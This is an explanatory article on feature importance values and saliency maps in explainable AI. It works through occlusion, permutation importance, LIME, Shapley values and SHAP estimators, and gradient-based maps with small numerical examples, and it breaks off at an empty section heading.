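# Feature importance values and saliency maps as explanations of machine learning models

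## What do feature importance values and saliency maps show?

A feature importance explanation gives each part of a machine learning model's input a number for how much it mattered to the model's output. A saliency map displays these numbers over the input image or text. Both come from explainable AI, the branch of machine learning research that tries to make trained models understandable to people.

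A trained model is a function that takes features and returns a score. A *feature* here is one unit of the input that receives a number in the explanation, such as a column in a table of loan applicants, a pixel or region in a photograph, or a word in a film review. The *score* may be a price, a probability, or the strength of the evidence for a label such as "greyhound". Training adjusts the function's internal numbers, called parameters, until the scores fit a large collection of examples.

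A person can directly read a small function, such as a lender's model with two features and three parameters, which fits on one line. A large neural network can't be read this way because it has millions or billions of parameters across many layers, no parameter has a meaning that someone could look up, and the effect of changing one pixel depends on the values of the other pixels. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) calls a model a black box if its function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if a company owns it and keeps it secret.

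Feature importance is usually a *post-hoc* explanation, computed after the model has been trained. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with the "ante-hoc" approach, where the designer shapes the model from the start so that an explanation is easy to extract. The post-hoc approach lets the builder pick whichever model predicts best and explain it later. Rudin thinks this is a bad trade-off for high-stakes decisions, because an explanation that matched everything the model computes would be the model itself, so any smaller explanation must be wrong somewhere. This objection applies with some force to feature importance, which gives only one number per feature.

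The explanation also concerns the model, not the world. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* includes a photograph of an octopus that a network labels "eel" with a probability of 70 percent. An importance map for that prediction should highlight the pixels that contributed to the "eel" score. A map that traced the octopus's arms might appeal more to the viewer but be a worse explanation of the prediction.

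### One number per feature

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the explanation as a vector, an ordered list of numbers, that distributes credit or blame for a prediction among the input features. Each feature gets one number, called its *importance value*, and assigning these values is called *attribution*. Terminology varies in the literature, and *Saliency Maps* lists seven names for the image version, including sensitivity map, feature relevance and feature contribution.

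The way importance values are displayed depends on the data. For a table, they usually appear as a bar chart with one bar per column, pointing right for a positive value and left for a negative one. A photograph may have as many values as pixels, so software shows each value as a colour at the matching position in the image. In the usual scheme, according to Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, red marks features that raise the output being explained and blue marks features that suppress it. For text, the software shades the background of each word. Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, use the review "the movie is not that bad", where a reader would want to know whether the word "not" affected the model's output.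 The term "saliency map" comes from vision research, where it first meant a map of the places in a scene that draw human eyes.

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, sorted explanations into 14 types by the format of what the user receives. Three of the types matter here:

- "Feature importance" is a set of graded scores, one per feature.
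- "Heatmap" is a map in two or more dimensions that highlights graded values, whether these stand for attribution, sensitivity or something else inside the network.
- "Localization" is binary: a word, a column or a box in the image is either in or out.

Under this wording, a sentence with graded shading would seem to count as feature importance, since a sentence has only one dimension, while a sentence with three words underlined would count as localization. Whether the values are graded or binary matters more than the number of dimensions. A bar chart and a heat map can hold the same values, but turning a graded list into a binary one by keeping only what exceeds a threshold discards the amounts.

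Nauta and colleagues point out that the features in an explanation need not be the model's inputs. An image network receives pixels, but the explanation may score whole regions, such as a dog's head or the sky behind it. Each value then applies to a region as a whole, and somebody has chosen that region's boundaries.

An explanation is *local* if it concerns one prediction, such as why this applicant scored 8, and *global* if it concerns the model's behaviour over a whole dataset, such as which columns the lender's model relies on in general. Image maps are nearly always local, because the same pixel can show a dog's ear in one photograph and sky in the next, so averaging the two maps would mean little.

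A positive value means the feature raised the model's score for one particular output, and a negative value means it lowered that score. A network with a thousand labels produces a thousand scores for each photograph, so there are a thousand possible lists of feature importance values for the same photograph. A patch of fur may have a positive value for "husky" and a negative one for "flute".

### A loan score worked by hand

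Suppose a lender scores applicants with the formula

score = 10 + 2a − 3b

where a is the number of years in the current job and b the number of missed payments. One applicant has a = 5 and b = 4 and scores 10 + 10 − 12 = 8. The average applicant has a = 3 and b = 1 and scores 10 + 6 − 3 = 13. How important was each feature to the 8?

A reasonable answer is how much the score changes per unit change in a feature. One more year in the job adds 2 points, and one more missed payment subtracts 3. These *sensitivities* are the weights in the formula.

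An equally reasonable question is why this applicant scored 5 points below the average. Answering it requires a *baseline*, an input to compare with, which here is the average applicant. For a linear model, Letzgus and colleagues calculate a feature's contribution as its weight times the difference between its value and its baseline value. The job contributes 2 × (5 − 3) = +4 and the missed payments contribute −3 × (4 − 1) = −9.

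| Feature | Applicant | Average | Sensitivity | Contribution relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years in job (a) | 5 | 3 | 2 | +4 |
| Missed payments (b) | 4 | 1 | −3 | −9 |
| Score | 8 | 13 | | −5 |

The contributions add up to −5, which is the whole difference between the model's output for this applicant (8) and its output at the baseline (13). This property is called *completeness*. The constant 10 cancels out because every applicant gets it. The sensitivities add up to −1, which is the combined effect of one more year and one more missed payment and does not explain why this applicant scored 8.

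"Importance" therefore has two meanings even in this very simple model, and they behave differently. For a second applicant with a = 5 and b = 1, the sensitivities are still 2 and −3, as they are for everyone, but the contribution of missed payments is zero because this applicant has an average number of them. If the lender records job tenure in months, its sensitivity falls from 2 points per year to one sixth of a point per month, so tenure looks trivial beside missed payments even though the lender's decisions haven't changed. The contribution of tenure stays at +4, because 24 months above the average at one sixth of a point each is still 4 points. Letzgus and colleagues consider it an advantage that contributions can have the same unit as the prediction, such as money, energy or points.

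Both measures put missed payments first in the loan example, but they can also rank features differently. Ancona and colleagues imagine a model that predicts the capital two investments will yield in ten years as 1.05 times the amount in the first plus 10 times the amount in the second. Suppose an investor puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. By sensitivity, the second matters about ten times as much, which is useful for deciding where to put the next dollar. By contribution, measured against investing nothing, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second for only $10,000, which is useful for explaining where the total came from. (Ancona and colleagues call the sensitivities "local" and the contributions "global", in senses unrelated to those used above.) *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) also treats both quantities as natural for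 a linear model, with the weights as a global attribution and the weights times the inputs as a local one.

Early saliency maps for neural networks show sensitivities. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) started with a linear score, where the size of a pixel's weight defines its importance. They extended this idea to a neural network by approximating it with a linear function near the given image. They kept only the absolute values of the weights, so a pixel that would raise the "dog" score if it were brighter looks the same on the map as one that would lower it by the same amount.

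Contributions depend on the choice of baseline, unlike sensitivities in a linear model, so a contribution is hard to interpret unless its baseline is stated. If the baseline is an applicant with zero years and zero missed payments, who scores 10, the contributions above become +10 and −12. The average is a common choice, and Sarpong and Commey list others in regular use: an input of all zeros, a draw from the training data, or, for images, a blurred copy.

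With real data, a feature can be important in one sense and unimportant in another, as Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) find in *Null importance*. Suppose the lender's records also include each applicant's telephone prefix, which the formula ignores. The prefix has no functional importance, because the model's output never depends on it. It may still have statistical importance, if people with certain prefixes repay more often, and predictive importance, if a model with access to it could make smaller errors. It would have causal importance only if giving someone a new prefix changed whether they repay, which is hard to believe. Saliency maps show functional importance. The −9 for missed payments describes the lender's formula and is not evidence that missed payments cause later default. Sarpong and Commey identify confusing attribution with causal effect as a major source of misreading in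 high-stakes uses.

### What the list leaves out

A linear model adds up its features' contributions, so a list of those contributions loses little. Most models worth explaining are not additive, and a list can hide how their features interact. Suppose one lender's model gives an applicant 1 point for having both a guarantor and collateral and nothing for having only one, while another lender's model gives half a point for each. An applicant with both scores 1 under either model. Against a baseline applicant with neither, any list that treats the two features alike and adds up to the score must give each feature one half, for both models. Yet losing the guarantor would lower the applicant's score by 1 point with the first lender and by half a point with the second.

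A list of one value per feature cannot show how features combine, however the values are computed. Ancona and colleagues explain that one number per feature leaves too few degrees of freedom to capture nonlinear interactions. They asked whether the values for a group of features add up to the change in the output when the whole group is removed. They proved that, for the methods they compared, this holds for groups of every size only if the model behaves linearly.

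Saliency maps also leave out the steps of the computation. They show which parts of an image a network uses, but not how it uses them. A bright patch over a dog's face is compatible with a network that responds to the shape of the ears, the texture of the fur, or the edge between dog and background. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog with two maps, one for the evidence that it shows a Siberian husky and one for the evidence that it shows a transverse flute. The maps look essentially the same. One photograph cannot establish how often this happens, but the argument does not depend on it being common.

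A reader also can't tell from a list of feature importance values what would have to change for the output to be different. *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (2026) gives an example of a linear model in which the first feature has weight 1 and value 1, and the second has weight −1 and value −1. Each feature contributes +1 to the output. If someone took these contributions as advice and raised both features by the same amount, the output would not change, because the two effects cancel.

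Other forms of explanation supply some of these things. Suppose the lender refuses anyone who scores below 10. A rule might state that the lender refuses applicants with fewer than six years in the job and at least four missed payments. This shows a combination of features that is enough for the result, but not how much each one counted. A counterfactual describes a changed input that gets a different result. For example, with three missed payments instead of four, the score would have been 11 and the lender would have agreed. Bodria and colleagues give a counterfactual for text, where removing "not" from "the movie is not that bad" changes the prediction from positive to negative. An explanation by example would show the applicant earlier cases typical of those the lender refused.

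The borders between explanation formats are not strict. Nauta and colleagues do not count counterfactuals as a separate format, because they answer a different question but are presented in one of the existing formats. Letzgus and colleagues note that one can also build a counterfactual from importance values by removing the most relevant features. For the applicant with the score of 8, that would mean reducing missed payments from four to the average of one. The score would rise to 17, well above the threshold, but reducing missed payments to three would have been enough.

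## How is importance measured by removing or changing features?

In the lender's model, the −9 for missed payments came from a weight in the formula. Someone who can't see the formula can get the same number by running the model twice, once on the applicant's real record (score 8) and once with missed payments set to the average (score 17), and subtracting the second score from the first. This works for any model that person can run, even if a company keeps its formula secret. Researchers call such methods *model-agnostic*.

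In a linear model the difference is the same whatever values the other features have. In most other models it isn't, and model-agnostic methods differ mainly in what they do with the other features while one feature changes. A very small model is enough to show this:

f = 2x₁ + 4x₁x₂

Suppose that both features equal 1 in the input to explain and 0 in the baseline. The second term is an *interaction*, because it adds its 4 points only when both features are present. The model has four possible outputs:

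| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 |

The output rises from 0 at the baseline to 6 at the input, so an explanation that satisfies completeness would have to give x₁ and x₂ values that add up to 6.

### Removing one feature at a time

*Occlusion* sets one feature to its baseline value, leaves all the others as they are, and records how far the output falls:

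occlusion value of feature i = f(input) − f(input with feature i at its baseline)

Removing x₁ lowers the output from 6 to 0, so its value is 6. Removing x₂ lowers the output from 6 to 2, so its value is 4. The two values add up to 10, which is 4 more than the original output. The interaction between the features contributes 4 points and disappears when either feature is removed, so occlusion counts it twice. Each value correctly measures how much the output falls when that feature alone is removed, but it would be a mistake to add the values up or read them as shares of the output.

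Occlusion can also underestimate a feature's importance. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, use the logical expression "1 OR 1", which is true if at least one of its two parts is true. Hiding either part changes nothing, because the other still makes the expression true. Hiding one part at a time therefore gives both zero importance, even though only they make the expression true. Similarly, in a photograph of two dogs, covering either dog may leave the "dog" score unchanged, and both would be rated unimportant.

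Zeiler and Fergus made the method well known for images with *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). To test whether an image network locates the object it names or relies on the surroundings, they covered part of a photograph with a grey square, ran the network, and recorded the probability of the correct label. They repeated this with the square in different positions and mapped the probabilities. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. A second map showed the most probable label for each position. It was "Pomeranian" nearly everywhere, but it changed to "tennis ball" when the square covered the face and left the ball visible.

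These experiments also showed that the image region that most strongly activates part of a network can differ from the region that most affects the network's output. In a photograph of a car, Zeiler and Fergus found that the most strongly activated pattern detector in the fifth layer responded to text on the car, but the probability of the correct label was most sensitive to the wheel.

Occlusion takes little compute, since it needs one run of the model for each feature or position of the square, plus one for the unaltered input. Its result depends on the size of the square and on what fills it. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a 2014 variant by Zhou and colleagues that uses a patch of random pixels instead of plain grey. A grey square can itself affect the network's output. Researchers disagree about what should stand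 in for an absent feature, and the choice has a large effect on the importance values.

### Shuffling a column

Occlusion explains one prediction, while *permutation importance* measures how much a model relies on a column of a table in general. It shuffles the column's values across all the rows. The column still contains the same values, but they are no longer connected to the rest of the row or to the correct answer. The column's importance value is the resulting rise in the model's error.

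The method comes from Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*. A random forest is a large collection of decision trees that vote on a label, where each tree learns from a different random sample of the data. Every tree therefore leaves out some rows, which can serve to test it. Breiman's procedure uses these left-out rows:

1. After building a tree, shuffle the values of one column among the rows that the tree did not learn from.
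2. Run the shuffled rows through the tree and save the labels it gives them.
3. Once all trees are finished, take the most common saved label for each row and compare it with the true label.
4. Report the percentage by which the error rate exceeds the rate with every column intact.

One of Breiman's datasets contains the votes of 435 members of the US Congress on 16 issues, and the forest predicts each member's party from these votes. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error. A forest that used only the fourth vote had an error rate of 4.3 percent, about the same as with all 16.

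In a diabetes dataset, column 2 had the highest importance, followed by columns 8 and 6. The error was 29.7 percent with column 2 alone and 23.1 percent with all columns. Adding column 8 to column 2 reduced the error only to 29.4 percent, while adding column 6 instead reduced it to 26.4 percent. Breiman attributes this to column 8 carrying some of the same information as column 2. If two columns are identical, a forest uses each about equally often, and shuffling either one raises the error by the same amount. But a forest that already has one of them gains nothing from the other. Permutation importance therefore measures how much worse a trained model would predict if a column were shuffled, not how much worse a new model would do without that column.

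Suppose a dataset for the small model contains the four combinations of x₁ and x₂ equally often, and the correct answer always equals f. Shuffling x₁ changes its value in half the rows. In those rows, the output moves by 2 points where x₂ is 0 and by 6 points where x₂ is 1, so the average error rises from 0 to 2. Shuffling x₂ also changes half the rows, but the output moves by 4 points where x₁ is 1 and not at all where x₁ is 0, so the average error rises to 1. The importance values, in units of error, are 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. These values depend on the dataset as well as the model. If x₂ were 0 in every row, shuffling it would change nothing and its importance would be zero, even though the formula is the same.

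Permutation importance needs the correct answers because it measures error, whereas occlusion needs only the model's output. The two can also disagree about a column of pure noise. Suppose a model has learned to depend heavily on applicants' telephone prefixes, which are unrelated to repayment or to any other column. Occlusion would give the prefix large values, because the output changes when the prefix is removed. Permutation importance would be close to zero on new data, because the real prefixes predict repayment no better than shuffled ones. In the terms of Raskutti and colleagues, occlusion measures functional importance, while permutation importance is closer to predictive importance.

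### Fitting a simple model to altered copies

Changing one feature at a time does not show what happens when several change together. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which removes many features at random and then summarises the results with a small linear model.

LIME first translates the input into parts that a person can recognise, each of which is either present or absent. For text these are words. For an image they are *superpixels*, connected patches of similar pixels, and an absent patch turns grey. The model itself may work with something quite different, such as long lists of numbers that represent words. The method then goes through these steps:

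1. Make thousands of altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts missing.
2. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
3. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. Choose a small number K of parts, and fit a linear formula with those parts to the recorded outputs.

The coefficients of the linear formula are the importance values. In the notation of Ribeiro and colleagues, z is an altered copy, z′ is the list of ones and zeros that records which parts it contains, and g is the linear formula. The fit minimises

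Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]², with π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight π falls as the distance grows. The limit of K parts keeps the explanation short enough to read. For images, Ribeiro and colleagues set K to 10.

The small model has only two parts, so four copies cover every case. Suppose each missing part divides a copy's weight by three:

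| x₁ present | x₂ present | Output of f | Weight | Output of the fitted formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 6 | 1 | 5.75 |
| yes | no | 2 | 1/3 | 2.75 |
| no | yes | 0 | 1/3 | 0.75 |
| no | no | 0 | 1/9 | −2.25 |

The best fit is g = −2.25 + 5z₁ + 3z₂, so the importance values are 5 and 3. The formula is most accurate for the original input, which has the most weight, but even there it gives 5.75 instead of 6, because no sum of separate effects can reproduce an interaction. The values also depend on the choice of σ, which sets how fast the weights fall. If copies with missing parts have almost no weight, the values approach 6 and 4, the same as with occlusion. If all four copies have equal weight, the values are 4 and 2.

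A LIME value measures how much the output rises on average when a feature is present, across altered copies of the input, with closer copies given more weight.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The classifier correctly labeled 94 percent of posts it had not been trained on. For one post, however, LIME gave high importance to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training posts, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group. The classifier had learned a quirk of the collection that would not help it classify text from elsewhere, and its accuracy score did not reveal this.

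The time an explanation takes depends on the number of copies and the speed of the model. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 copies. Explaining one prediction by Inception, a large image network from Google, took them about ten minutes.

They also name two limits. First, the chosen parts may be unable to express what the model does. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", removing patches won't reveal that rule, because every remaining patch is still sepia. Second, if the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear formula will describe it well. This second problem is at least detectable, since the software can report how closely the formula matched the model's outputs on the altered copies.

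### Averaging over every order

Occlusion gives x₁ and x₂ a total of 10 points when there are 6 to share. One way to divide exactly 6 is to start at the baseline and add the features one after the other, crediting each with the change it causes. The total then always comes out right, but the shares depend on the order:

| Order | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ first, then x₂ | 2 | 4 |
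| x₂ first, then x₁ | 6 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | 2 |

The averages in the last row are the *Shapley values*. A feature's Shapley value is how much it adds to the output, on average, when the features are added one at a time in random order.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the idea in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*, for games in which players cooperate and then divide the proceeds. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) gives the example of traders who each own one glove, where a matching pair is worth a dollar and a single glove is worth nothing. If one trader has a left glove and two have right gloves, the owner of the left glove gets about 67 cents and the other two get about 17 cents each. The left glove's owner gets more because that glove is scarce, but the other two still get something because in some orders of joining one of them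 completes the pair.

To explain a prediction, the features take the place of the players. A *coalition* is a set of features that are present, and its worth v(S) is the model's output with the features in S present and the rest absent, minus the output with none present. The Shapley value of feature i among d features is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all coalitions S without feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is what feature i adds to the coalition. The first is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order.

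Štrumbelj and Kononenko used this value to explain single predictions by any classifier, and derived it in a different way. They split the output into the separate effect of each feature and the extra effect of each combination of features, then divided each combination's extra effect equally among its members. In the small model, x₁ has an effect of 2 on its own, x₂ has none, and the combination adds 4. Each feature gets half of that 4, so x₁ gets 2 + 2 = 4 and x₂ gets 0 + 2 = 2.

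The same rule fixes the "1 OR 1" case. When both parts are unknown and equally likely to be true or false, the expression is true with probability 3/4. Learning that either part is true raises this to 1, an increase of 1/4, and learning the other part then adds nothing. The separate effects are 1/4 each and the combination has an effect of −1/4, so each part gets 1/8 instead of zero.

#### The axioms

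What distinguishes the Shapley value from other ways of dividing the output is a proof that only one rule meets a short list of conditions, or axioms. In their usual form there are four:

- *Efficiency*: the values add up to the worth of the full coalition. For a prediction this is completeness.
- *Symmetry*: two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same value.
- *Dummy*: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
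- *Additivity*: if a game is the sum of two games, each feature's value is the sum of its values in the two.

Shapley's own version has three, as Sobolev, in *Shapley value*, sets out, because his efficiency axiom already excludes features that contribute nothing.

The small model shows why only one answer satisfies all four axioms. Split f into 2x₁ and 4x₁x₂. In the first part, x₂ is a dummy and gets nothing, so by efficiency x₁ gets all 2 points. In the second part, the two features are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency they get 2 points each. By additivity, the totals are 4 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. The general proof, which Sarpong and Commey outline, works the same way. Any game is a weighted sum of simple games in which a certain group of players earns one point if all of them are present. The other three axioms determine the values in each simple game, and additivity combines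 them.

Dropping an axiom allows other rules. Occlusion satisfies symmetry, dummy and additivity but breaks efficiency. So does the Banzhaf value, a rule that gives every coalition the same weight instead of every order. The two rules agree when there are only two features. For the product of three features, each equal to 1, the Shapley value gives each feature 1/3, while the Banzhaf value gives each 1/4 and leaves a quarter of the output unassigned. (This is also why LIME with equal weights matched the Shapley values above. The match does not hold in general for more than two features.)

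Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the approach its most widely used name, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They observed that LIME and five other methods all explain an output as a constant plus one number for each feature that is present. They proved that only the Shapley values have this form and meet three conditions. First, the explanation must reproduce the model's output for the input in question. Second, an absent feature must get zero. Third, under *consistency*, if a feature adds at least as much in one model as in another, whatever other features are present, its value must not be lower in the first model. Consistency goes back to Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, who showed that a similar condition can replace both additivity and the dummy axiom. This matters to the case for Shapley values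 because additivity is convenient for proofs but harder to defend as a requirement of fairness than the other axioms.

Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME, with its original weights, does not give Shapley values and so must break at least one of the three conditions. In the small example it broke the first, because the fitted formula gave 5.75 instead of the model's output of 6.

The uniqueness proof is narrower than its wording suggests because it takes as given what the model outputs when some features are absent. Different choices for that output lead to different Shapley values for the same prediction. Lundberg and Lee use the average output over inputs that share the known features' values, while Štrumbelj and Kononenko average over all possible values of the unknown features, counting each equally.

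Dividing an interaction equally between features is also a convention about fairness, and the resulting number matches no single experiment on the model. The Shapley value of x₁ is 4, but removing x₁ from the input lowers the output by 6, and adding x₁ to the baseline raises it by 2. A reader who uses the Shapley value to predict the effect of removing x₁ underestimates the drop by a third, while occlusion gives the correct figure of 6.

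The same rule can also measure importance over a whole dataset. Sarpong and Commey describe SAGE, which applies the rule to the model's average accuracy instead of its output for one input. Each feature's value is then its share of the model's predictive performance. They cite counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen against using these shares to decide which features to keep, since the axioms do not guarantee that the features with the highest values form the best set.

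### The cost of exact Shapley values

The Shapley formula requires the model's output for every coalition, and d features form 2ᵈ coalitions. Two features form 4, 20 form about a million, and 30 form about a billion. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at around 20 features. A photograph divided into 50 regions far exceeds that limit, as does a paragraph of text.

The simplest remedy is to sample some of the orders. Štrumbelj and Kononenko pick a random order and a random other input. They copy the values of all features that come before feature i in the order from the input being explained into the other input. They run the model on the result, copy in feature i as well, and run the model again. The difference between the two outputs is one sample, and the average of many samples approaches the Shapley value. For a model that outputs a probability, about 65,000 samples per feature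 bring 99 percent of the estimates to within 0.01 of the true value in the worst case, however many features there are. In their tests, about a thousand samples per feature were often enough for a fairly small error. Halving the typical error takes four times as many samples. The total work also grows with the number of features. On a laptop of the time, explaining one prediction with 279 features took over an hour for one of the slower models.

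#### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

*KernelSHAP*, from Lundberg and Lee, turns the problem into a regression like the one in LIME. It fits a constant plus one number per feature to the outputs for different coalitions, but with weights that follow from the axioms:

π(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ]

Here C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of size |S|. The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so the fitted formula must match the model exactly at the baseline and the input. Very small and very large coalitions get far more weight than medium-sized ones. With 15 features, the weight is 1/15 for a coalition of one feature and 1/25,740 for a coalition of seven.

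In the small model, the two exact matches force the constant to be 0 and φ₁ + φ₂ to be 6. The two coalitions with one feature have equal weights, and their outputs are 2 and 0, so the fit minimises (2 − φ₁)² + (0 − φ₂)². The solution is again φ₁ = 4 and φ₂ = 2.

With all 2ᵈ coalitions, the regression gives the exact Shapley values but saves no work, so in practice the software samples a few thousand coalitions. Each run of the model then helps estimate the values of all features. *PolySHAP* (2026) explains that when orders are sampled instead, each run helps estimate the values of at most two.

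*TreeSHAP*, which Lundberg and colleagues developed later, computes Shapley values without sampling for models made of decision trees. The values are exact for the chosen meaning of an absent feature. Each leaf of a tree depends only on the features along the path to it, so a leaf at the end of a five-step path depends on at most five features, and all others are dummies. By additivity, the model's Shapley values are the sums of the values for its leaves. Sarpong and Commey give the running time as proportional to T × L × D², for T trees with L leaves each and a depth of D. For 100 trees with 32 leaves each and a depth of 5, this product is 80,000, while 50 features have more than 10¹⁵ coalitions.

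#### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

Neural networks have no such shortcut, and recent work has mostly tried to improve accuracy without more model runs. Some of this work is about which coalitions to evaluate. Leverage SHAP (Musco and Witter, 2025) keeps KernelSHAP's regression but samples coalitions by their *leverage*, a measure of how much a single data point can influence a regression's result. According to *RelShap* (2026), all coalitions of the same size have the same leverage, so Leverage SHAP only needs a rule for how many to draw of each size. It then corrects the regression weights for this choice.

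Another technique, *paired sampling*, evaluates each coalition together with its complement, the set of all features not in the coalition. Any part of the model's behaviour that is the same for both cancels out of the Shapley formula, so evaluating them together removes this source of noise from the estimate.

*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) gives sample sizes for such methods that grow much more slowly than 2ⁿ, the number of coalitions of n features. If the model's outputs stay within fixed bounds and the main part of the error has its usual size, a sample that grows like n log⁴ n is enough to keep the remaining error terms small for KernelSHAP, and n log² n is enough for Leverage SHAP. With 100 features and natural logarithms, these expressions are about 45,000 and 2,100, before multiplying by constants that the result doesn't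 specify, while the number of coalitions is about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

Other researchers have changed the type of model fitted to the sampled outputs. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) describes the general method, which is to fit a substitute model whose exact Shapley values are quick to compute and report those values. KernelSHAP uses a linear substitute. *PolySHAP* adds terms for interactions, so its substitute could match 2x₁ + 4x₁x₂ exactly, which no linear formula can. Its estimates were more accurate than those from KernelSHAP and from sampling orders.

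Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, used decision trees as the substitute. Their method had up to 11 times less error than sampling orders, 6.5 times less than KernelSHAP and 3.4 times less than Leverage SHAP.

KernelSHAP, Leverage SHAP and PolySHAP all approach the true Shapley values as the number of evaluated coalitions nears 2ᵈ. But *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* points out that a flexible substitute of the wrong kind may never reach them, because its Shapley values are those of a different function. Witter and colleagues avoid this by combining the trees with random sampling, which can correct for the trees' errors.

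Testing an estimator requires the exact values, which were unavailable for neural networks with many features. *Verified SHAP* (2026) presents a method that computes them for networks and datasets where this was previously infeasible. Measured against these values, Leverage SHAP was more accurate than KernelSHAP, as in earlier tests on smaller problems. The tree-based estimator's errors varied widely between datasets, so the large gains that Witter and colleagues found do not reliably predict how well trees will do on a given neural network.

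Most of these estimators fix their sampling plan before they run the model, and the plan distinguishes coalitions only by size. *ShapleyOG* (2026) instead chooses coalitions based on the outputs so far. It uses a Gaussian process as its substitute, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction.

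## How is a saliency map computed inside a neural network?

Occlusion runs the model once per feature, and KernelSHAP runs it a few thousand times in total. Software with access to a network's parameters can often compute a value for every pixel in one extra pass, using calculus to find how each step of the computation affects the next. Covert and Lee (2022), in *Propagation-based explanations*, observe that such methods are the most popular for images because removing features is usually too slow.

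A neural network computes its score in layers. Each unit of a layer, called a neuron, multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple function to the sum. This function is usually the *ReLU*, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's *activation*. To compute a saliency map, software runs a *backward pass*, which starts from the score and calculates, layer by layer, how strongly the score depends on each activation and finally on each pixel. Training also uses backward passes to determine how to adjust the parameters, but computing a saliency map leaves the parameters unchanged.

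### The plain gradient

The gradient lists how fast the output changes when each feature changes by a tiny amount and the others stay the same. For the small model f = 2x₁ + 4x₁x₂, the two rates are

∂f/∂x₁ = 2 + 4x₂ and ∂f/∂x₂ = 4x₁

The gradient values for the two features are 6 and 4 at the input (1, 1), and 2 and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). Each value is a rate of change, in points of output per unit of the feature, and holds only at the input where the software computed it.

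In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed the gradient of the predicted probability as an explanation for any classifier. If a classifier outputs only a label, they first fit a smooth approximation to it. One of their classifiers predicted whether a chemical causes mutations. Molecules that contain a group of atoms called an epoxide usually cause mutations, and the gradient for this feature was positive for almost all of them. For steroids with an epoxide, however, it was almost always just below zero, an exception that a single global value for epoxides would have hidden. Chemists had known since the 1980s that epoxides do not have this effect in steroids, but nobody had given the classifier that information.

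Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to a large image network, where one backward pass gives the whole map. A colour photograph has three numbers per pixel and therefore three derivatives, so for each pixel they kept the derivative with the largest absolute value. They took the gradient of the raw class score. The probability of "dog" also rises when the scores of other labels fall, so a map of that probability would mix evidence for "dog" with evidence against the other labels.

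They also used the maps to draw boxes around objects, although the network had been trained only on labels, not boxes. In a 2013 competition that allowed five guesses per photograph, this method failed on 46.4 percent of the test images, compared with 29.9 percent for the winner, which was trained on boxes. Gradient maps therefore contain information about where an object is.

#### Features whose effect has levelled off

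A gradient can be zero for a feature that determines the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises steadily from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the function is flat, so the gradient is zero, even though x is the only feature and the output would be 0 if x were 0. Researchers call this *saturation*. In an image classifier, when the probability of "dog" is already close to 1, small changes to the pixels that made it high may barely affect it.

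Occlusion can fail in the same way, as it did for "1 OR 1". *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a neural network version of that example, which adds two inputs and caps the total at 1. When both inputs are 1, both gradients are also zero.

Baehrens and colleagues had already found a related case, in which the examples of one class lie between two groups of another class. The predicted probability of the middle class peaks at the centre of its group, so the gradient there is zero in every direction. Second derivatives, which measure how the slope changes, can still identify the feature that matters there, but not whether raising or lowering it matters more. In a completely flat region, the second derivatives are also zero.

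#### Changing the backward pass

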